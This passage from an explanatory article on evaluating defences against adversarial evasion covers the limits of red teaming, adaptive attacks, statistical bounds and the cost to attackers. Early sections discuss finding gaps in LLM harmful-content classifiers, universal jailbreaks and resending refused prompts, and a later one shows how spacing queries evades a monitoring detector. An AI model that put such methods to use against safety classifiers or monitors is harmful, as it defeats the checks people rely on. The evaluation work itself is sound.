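Here w_i is the weight in dimension i, l_i and u_i are the box's lower and upper limits in that dimension, and b is a constant. As with the toy spam filter, if even this lowest sum is above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

No classifier passed, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes. But the classifiers had already missed some of the toxic texts used to define the boxes, and any box containing a missed text must fail. Running the classifiers on those texts would have revealed the same weakness.

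Kezins and colleagues also fitted a probability distribution to the hidden states and calculated the share of it that each classifier would flag. The table compares this share with results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts. The balanced threshold trades off missing harmful texts against flagging harmless ones, and the strict threshold is low enough to catch every harmful test text.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts blocked | Share of distribution flagged |
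|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | balanced | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | strict | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | balanced | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | strict | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same for both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT has a perfect share, but it also blocks 59 of 100 harmless texts. The Llama classifier did best on the test texts, yet 20% of its distribution was below the threshold. An attacker can search for the part of this distribution that the classifier misses, rather than drawing prompts at random. The search isn't simple, because nobody can convert a chosen hidden state back into a prompt. The results don't cover kinds of harm missing from the sample, or prompts whose hidden states fall outside the region.

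### Hours, prizes and attempts

Without a norm to bound the attacker, developers can measure how much effort a bypass takes. In red teaming, people try to defeat a system on its owner's behalf. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, reports a defence against universal jailbreaks over thousands of hours of red teaming. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a prompt that works once. The time needed to find the first one is therefore a natural measure of effort. This measure resembles Lowd and Meek's minimal cost but includes the work of searching.

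If testers found general bypasses at a constant average rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%. If a 3,000-hour test finds none, the true rate for those testers is therefore probably lower. But a thousand equally skilled people working for three hours each would match the whole test, and people with better skills or new methods might need much less time. Kezins and colleagues object that red teaming establishes "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". The same limit applies to AutoAttack on images, but AutoAttack runs the same search on every model, while the search covered by an hour of expert work varies.

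If nobody claims a bounty for bypassing a safeguard, people may have tried and failed, or may have thought the prize was too small for the work involved. Someone who could earn more by using a bypass than by reporting it also has a reason to keep it secret. An unclaimed bounty is therefore better evidence about attackers with little to gain than about those with a lot to gain.

Developers can also report how attack success varies with the number of attempts. This matters more for language models than for most classifiers because language models usually generate text partly at random. Resending a refused prompt can produce a different answer, so it counts as a new attempt.

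The judge's errors also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and notes that standard evaluations count a success if the judge flags any answer. It therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. More flagged answers make it more likely that at least one is really harmful, but only if the judge's mistakes aren't all of the same kind.

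## How to evaluate a defence against evasion

An evaluation of a defence against evasion has to begin with the attackers. Suppose a messaging service wants to know whether its spam filter will stop two of them. One sells counterfeit watches and earns $10 for each advertisement that gets through. The other is a fraudster who expects to make $20,000 by delivering one fake invoice to one company. The filter can be good enough against the watch seller and useless against the fraudster.

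### Describing the attacker

The tester first identifies what each attacker wants and what the message must still do when it arrives. The watch seller's message has to contain a readable offer and a way to pay. The invoice has to contain the fraudster's account number and look genuine to an accountant. The tester also needs a way to check that each message meets these requirements. A program can confirm that a payment link works, but people who handle invoices need to judge whether an invoice looks genuine.

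The evaluator should then list everything the attackers can submit, such as text, pictures, links and attachments, and anything they can't change, such as the age of an account. The list should include whether they choose the starting point. The watch seller can write any advertisement from scratch, while the fraudster has to imitate a supplier the company already pays. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the game repeats. If the watch seller can see which messages the filter blocked and send new ones tomorrow, a test on one fixed batch of messages doesn't represent that attacker.

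The tester then decides what the attackers know. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that attackers know how the defence works, a rule that security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs. A fixed random number added to every score doesn't qualify, because attackers can find it by subtracting the score they expected from the one they got. The key that scrambles bytes for Gmail's file router may be hard to replace, because the model was trained on bytes scrambled with that key and would presumably need retraining for a new one.

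There is a case against being so generous to the attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers hold defences to a far stricter standard than attacks. The paper examines a published attack on software that flags hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker makes extra, innocent-looking requests for records to hide the unjustified one. Even the version for a partly informed attacker assumes knowledge of about 30% of a week's requests, or 24,749. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. Someone in the IT department might know of far more, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

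Both positions are reasonable, so the tester can run the test twice, once with an attacker who knows everything about the filter and once with an attacker who knows only what a real one could realistically learn. If the filter blocks 98% of attacks in the realistic test and 10% in the full-knowledge test, nearly all its protection comes from secrecy, and a leak could let about 90% of attacks through.

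The last items are how many tries and how much money the attacker has. A limit on tries makes sense for queries to the live service, which can count them, but makes little sense for computation the attacker does privately. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000.

### Testing the whole system

For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate didn't fix these weaknesses. Models also acted on each other's outputs, so when one failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process something it hadn't been trained to handle.

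The toy spam filter could easily have this problem. Suppose a second program reads the text in pictures and passes the words to the filter. If the program can't read a decorative typeface, it passes on no words, the message scores 0, and the filter delivers it. A test of the filter alone would not reveal this, nor would a test of the second program that counted empty output as harmless.

Testers should therefore send complete messages through everything between the attacker and the victim, including rate limits, bans and human reviewers. They should have the owner's permission and send only to accounts they control.

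The filter also has to run at a false-alarm rate the service can tolerate. Suppose the service carries a million legitimate messages a day and can accept wrongly blocking 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. A laboratory result for a filter that blocks 5% of legitimate messages is of little use, because that filter would block 50,000 a day. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for a ROC curve, which shows how the share of attacks caught rises with the share of legitimate inputs wrongly rejected. The operator can read the detection rate at 0.1% from the curve. The tester should then repeat the attacks at that threshold, because a real attacker will target the threshold in use.

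### Cheap attacks first, then adaptive ones

Evasion takes only as much effort as the easiest attack that works, so it makes sense to look for that attack first. For the watch seller, easy attacks include sending an ordinary advertisement unchanged, replacing the obvious words, adding harmless text, and putting the offer in a picture. For an image classifier, they include random noise, rotations and standard attack software with its default settings. If one of these succeeds, the tester learns within an afternoon that the defence can be evaded.

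If existing attacks all fail against a new defence, the tester has learned little about how it would fare against a determined attacker. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers developed and tuned these attacks against earlier defences, so there is a good chance they will work badly against a new one. The tester has to work out why the defence stops them and then design an adaptive attack, which is one built around that reason. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

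The share of defences whose inventors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences. They had chosen the thirteen for variety, before they knew which would fail.

The first defence changed the network so that only the k strongest signals in each layer survived. Tiny changes to an image switched different signals on and off, so the model's output changed abruptly and the attack had no useful slope to follow. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image and followed that average for 100 steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The model had also been trained adversarially, and would have been more robust with that training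 alone.

Another defence added random noise to each input and measured how much the model's scores changed, assuming that the scores would change by a different amount for attacked images than for ordinary ones. Standard attacks did produce images that were too sensitive to noise or not sensitive enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary photograph from another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched the photograph's. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the random noise reduced it to 0%.

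The third defence passed images through several models, combined four measurements for each class and rejected any image with unusual scores. Its inventors had attacked all the parts at once and failed. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four measurements had much influence. They attacked that one and made the final scores resemble an ordinary image's, which reduced accuracy to 1%.

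In every case, the successful attack was simpler than the adaptive attacks in the defence's original paper. The inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and no single method of theirs would have beaten all thirteen defences. They claim only that the original tests didn't show that the defences worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 in most of the defences they attacked.

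A larger library of ready-made attacks helps, but doesn't replace this work. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues recombined the parts of known attacks into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. In tests on seven datasets, the best attack depended heavily on the data, the limits set for the attacker, and whether the model had adversarial training. A tester who always runs the same few attacks will therefore sometimes miss the strongest one.

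### Attack types the defender hasn't seen

Developers improve a filter by training it on attacks, so a test that uses the same attacks mostly measures how well the filter learned them. Carlini and colleagues warn that this is true even of an attack that was the strongest known when training began, because the model has since adapted to it.

The tester should hold out whole types of attack, not just some examples of each type. Suppose the service knows five ways of disguising an advertisement: misspelling, synonyms, padding with harmless text, pictures, and invisible characters. If the developers train the filter on some messages of all five types and the tester uses the rest, the result shows how the filter handles familiar tricks. To see how it handles unfamiliar ones, the tester can show the developers only the first three types and then test the filter on pictures and invisible characters.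 The second score will usually be lower, and it is more relevant to an attacker who invents something new.

If the filter fails on pictures and the developers fix that, the tester needs a new type of attack for the next round. It also helps if someone other than the developers does the testing. Evtimov and colleagues cite the long-standing security rule that a system's designers shouldn't be its only evaluators. A service that already has attackers can also hold out data by date, training on the messages it caught through June and testing on those from July.

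### Where a norm-bounded test belongs

If an attacker uploads a banned picture and can set every pixel, a norm-bounded test is a realistic part of the evaluation. The tester should also include crops, borders and rotations, since the attacker doesn't have to stay within the norm bound.

A norm-bounded test can help find ways to evade the spam filter. The tester searches for small changes to the feature vector that change the filter's decision, then tries to write real messages with those features. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues used this approach on Gmail's file router. They first attacked it without restrictions, then looked for changes that left the files working.

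Carlini and colleagues go further and write that a model without ℓp robustness will "almost certainly" lack robustness under more realistic threat models too. Experience with image classifiers supports this claim, but Filter B is a counterexample to it as a general rule. When a defence fails a norm-bounded test, the tester should therefore search for a real attack and report evasion only after finding one.

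Unlike a search by experts, the test takes little enough effort to run on every new version of a model, and it gives comparable results each time. It is therefore useful for detecting when an update has weakened the model, but not for deciding whether the fraudster will get through.

### Warning signs

When an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack is flawed. Some results can only mean that the attack is flawed, and the best known is hardness inversion, in which a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one. If an attacker who has the model's weights succeeds on 30% of inputs and one who can only send queries succeeds on 50%, the true success rate is at least 50%, and probably higher. This happened in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, where the gradient search over rotations did worse than ten random guesses.

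Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input, because averages can hide inputs on which a weaker attack succeeds and a stronger one fails. Suppose an attack that uses the model's weights succeeds on 70 of 100 images and one that only queries the model succeeds on 40. The averages are in the expected order, but if 15 of the 40 are images on which the stronger attack failed, the stronger attack isn't searching properly, and the two together succeed on 85. Small differences between averages can also arise by chance, so 48 successes for the stronger attack against 50 for the weaker is no cause for alarm.

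Carlini and colleagues describe several other checks:

| Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A larger limit on changes lowers the success rate | the search gets lost or has the wrong settings |
| Random changes find errors that the main attack missed | the main attack follows a misleading slope |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | the tester stopped too early |
| The attack fails even with the defence switched off | the attack doesn't work on anything |
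| Accuracy stays above guessing when the attacker can erase the image | the attack missed changes that must exist |

One of the thirteen defences failed the last check by its inventors' own figures. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the model's accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031.

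A tester who builds a new attack should also try it on a system with a known weakness, either a defence that others have already broken or one the tester has weakened on purpose. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure against another defence isn't evidence that the defence is robust. Passing every check doesn't prove that an evaluation is good, because a weak attack can pass them too. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

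### What a failed attack shows

A successful evasion is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a tester confirms that a message got through the whole system with its payload intact, then evasion is possible on the system as tested, however many earlier attempts failed. This may no longer be true once the service changes the filter, and it doesn't show how much the attack would cost a criminal.

When an attack fails, the tester learns only that this particular search found no evasion. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari identify the same asymmetry in attacks that reword a sentence. They say that a finite list of rewordings matches their theoretical attacker if it covers the possibilities closely enough. In the simplest case, the tester can try every possibility. If Filter A's mail service rejects messages longer than five words, only 21 combinations of flagged and ordinary words are possible, and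 six of those are working advertisements. If the filter blocks all six, the tester has proved that it resists this attacker. Real systems accept far too many different inputs for a tester to try them all.

The next best thing is a statistical limit. Suppose 300 independent tries of one attack all fail. If each try had a probability q of succeeding, the chance of that result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

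$$q = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

If an attack fails on all 300 tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds on at most about 1% of tries. As a rule of thumb, when every try fails, this limit is 3 divided by the number of tries. But if the true success rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%.

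| Failures in the test, no successes | 95% upper limit per try | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

To be reasonably confident that an attacker won't succeed, the tester needs nearly sixty times as many failed attacks as the attacker has tries. Running that many is feasible if the attack is automated or the attacker gets only three tries before a ban, but not if each attack takes an expert a day.

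The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If the 300 messages were 30 small variations on each of ten templates, and the variations of a template always passed or failed together, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26%. The limit also applies only to the attack in the test. However many times that attack failed, the limit can't be used to estimate how often an attack the tester didn't think of would succeed.

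A report that an attack failed is therefore only as informative as its description of the search. It should list the attacks, software and settings used, along with the number of tries, the hours worked, the testers' experience and the money spent. Cinà and colleagues count every query and every gradient calculation, so that a slow attack doesn't look better because it did more work. They also keep the best result an attack found during its run, whereas many programs return only the last.

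A curve of attack success against attacker effort is more useful than a single success rate. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, an attacker who tries for longer will do better. Publishing the code and the trained model lets others keep looking for attacks without first rebuilding the defence. Carlini and colleagues mention one group of evaluators who spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

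### The price of a success

For the messaging service, the test can now produce a price. Suppose each spam message has a 2% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The service bans an account after three blocked messages, and a new account costs the spammer $4. The chance that an account delivers at least one message before the ban is

$$1-0.98^3\approx 5.9\%$$

so the attacker needs 17 accounts on average, at a cost of 4 ÷ 0.059, or about $68. The watch seller earns $10 from a delivered advertisement and would lose $58 on it. (An account that succeeds can keep sending until its third block, which brings the average down to about $65 per delivery.) Unless accounts become much cheaper, around 60 cents each, this attacker should give up.

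The fraudster pays the same $68 for a chance to gain $20,000. Fifty accounts cost $200 and give a 95% chance of delivering at least one message. The filter deters the other attacker but not the fraudster, although it blocks 98% of messages from both.

The service can raise the price in several ways, and only one of them involves the model:

| Change | Average cost of the first success |
|---|---|
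| None | $68 |
| The filter lets through 1% instead of 2% | $135 |
| The service bans accounts after one block | $200 |
| An account costs $12 | $204 |
| The attacker has a copy of the filter and tests messages in private | $4 plus the search |

Banning an account after one block has a larger effect than halving the filter's error rate, but it also bans more legitimate users. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest messages, someone who sends 100 of them has a 39% chance of losing their account under this rule, compared with 1.4% if the service waits for three blocks. The last row matters most for the fraudster, because the service's rules don't apply to messages the fraudster never sends.

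### Measures around the model

Security engineers rarely expect a component to be perfect. Evtimov and colleagues describe the usual aim as raising the attacker's work factor, the resources a successful attack requires, above what the attacker stands to gain. They observed that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew the software and the models thoroughly. The researchers therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several wrong inputs, as a login page does after several wrong passwords.

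*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* makes the fullest case for such measures. The survey recommends barriers to sign-up, hand-written rules to check the model, regular retraining so that old attacks stop working, and random audits of the model's decisions. An audit gives an upper limit on the rate of attacks. By the arithmetic above, finding no attacks in 300 decisions implies a rate below about 1%, if the auditors can recognise an attack. On a service with a million messages a day, that could still be almost 10,000 attacks a day.

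Some measures make evasion worthless without preventing it. If the company phones its supplier before paying into a new account, the attacker earns nothing even if the fake invoice arrives. The survey describes a case in China where fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked videos to pass a tax system's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. It recommends fingerprints or, better, registration in person and a cryptographic key. A more robust face classifier would have been an indirect solution, because the fraudsters were showing it convincing faces.

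The survey also offers a simple calculation of when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every mistake costs the same and training is free, the two models break even when

$$z = A\,p$$

If a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust version may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. That is much less than the 8.5-point loss Bunzel measured for robust ImageNet models, which supports the survey's advice that most companies should not use robust models for now.

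The answer changes quickly if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. When an attack costs ten times as much, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points under the same equations. The survey accepts that the costs can differ this much, for instance when a fraudulent loan disappears abroad. But the calculation assumes that attacks always beat the ordinary model and succeed against the robust one no more often than it makes ordinary errors. A model that is robust only inside a norm ball doesn't satisfy that assumption unless attackers stay inside the ball, so the formula probably overstates such a model's value.

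Monitoring shows the promise and limits of system-level measures. Many attacks send a long series of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do. Eykholt and colleagues tested a gradient attack on an adversarially trained image classifier, starting from 100 photographs. With unlimited queries, the attack succeeded every time. They then added a detector that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new query closely resembled one of them. The attack then succeeded before the alarm for only 7 of the 100 photographs. This rose to 25 when the attacker sent 35 rounds of unrelated photographs between the real steps, and to almost 100 with longer gaps.

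Eykholt and colleagues argue that the detector still helps, because the extra queries take time and money and the attacker has to guess how long its memory is. That argument is fair for an attacker who must query the live system. But their gradient attacker has the model's weights, and a real attacker with the weights would compute the image on their own machine and send only the result. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary against an attacker who already has a working input. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, so the service has to compare queries from different users, and it may then flag innocent people who send similar images.

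Secrecy and frequent updates are both weak against a patient attacker. The survey cites a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. If tries are independent, eight of them at 33% give a 96% chance of at least one success. Updates can also be slow. Evtimov and colleagues found systems that had to keep an old model running beside the new one because other software depended on the old model's stored outputs, so known weaknesses remained exploitable for a long time.

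Antivirus software is the clearest case where measures around the model aren't enough. Researchers bought an antivirus product, extracted the pieces of text its detector associated with trusted programs, and got malware past the detector by adding them. The company can't limit how many times an attacker tries, because every customer has a copy. The survey concludes that a better model is one of the few options here. The model has to withstand large additions of harmless text, as a monotonic classifier does, so robustness to small changes wouldn't help.

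The survey also recommends robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on, since their attackers are rich or have a lot to gain. It adds that robust models will become more worthwhile for everyone else as companies close the easier routes of attack, because attacking the model will eventually be the easiest route left.

### Which result supports which claim

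| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One working attack gets through the whole system, and the tester has checked the payload | Evasion is possible for an attacker with the same knowledge and resources |
| An attack fools the model alone | The model has a weakness that may be useful in an attack on the system |
| A changed feature vector fools the model | The model isn't robust at that point; evasion also needs a working input with those features |
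| A model keeps 75% accuracy under a norm-bounded attack | Its robust accuracy is at most 75% for that norm and budget |
| A certificate covers 60% of test inputs, with correct predictions | Robust accuracy on that test set is at least 60% for that norm and budget, with the certificate's stated confidence |
| 300 independent tries of one attack all fail | That attack succeeds on at most about 1% of tries, with 95% confidence |
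| Skilled people attack the system for a stated time and fail | People with those skills, methods and access didn't find a way past it in that time |
| The defence stops types of attack that its developers hadn't seen | Its protection extends to those types |
| A stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one | The stronger attack is faulty, and the defence is no better than the weaker attack's result |
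| A success costs $68 on the live service | Attackers who earn less than that per success, and can't test in private, lose money |
| A proof or an exhaustive test covers every useful input the attacker can submit | The system has evasion resistance against that attacker |
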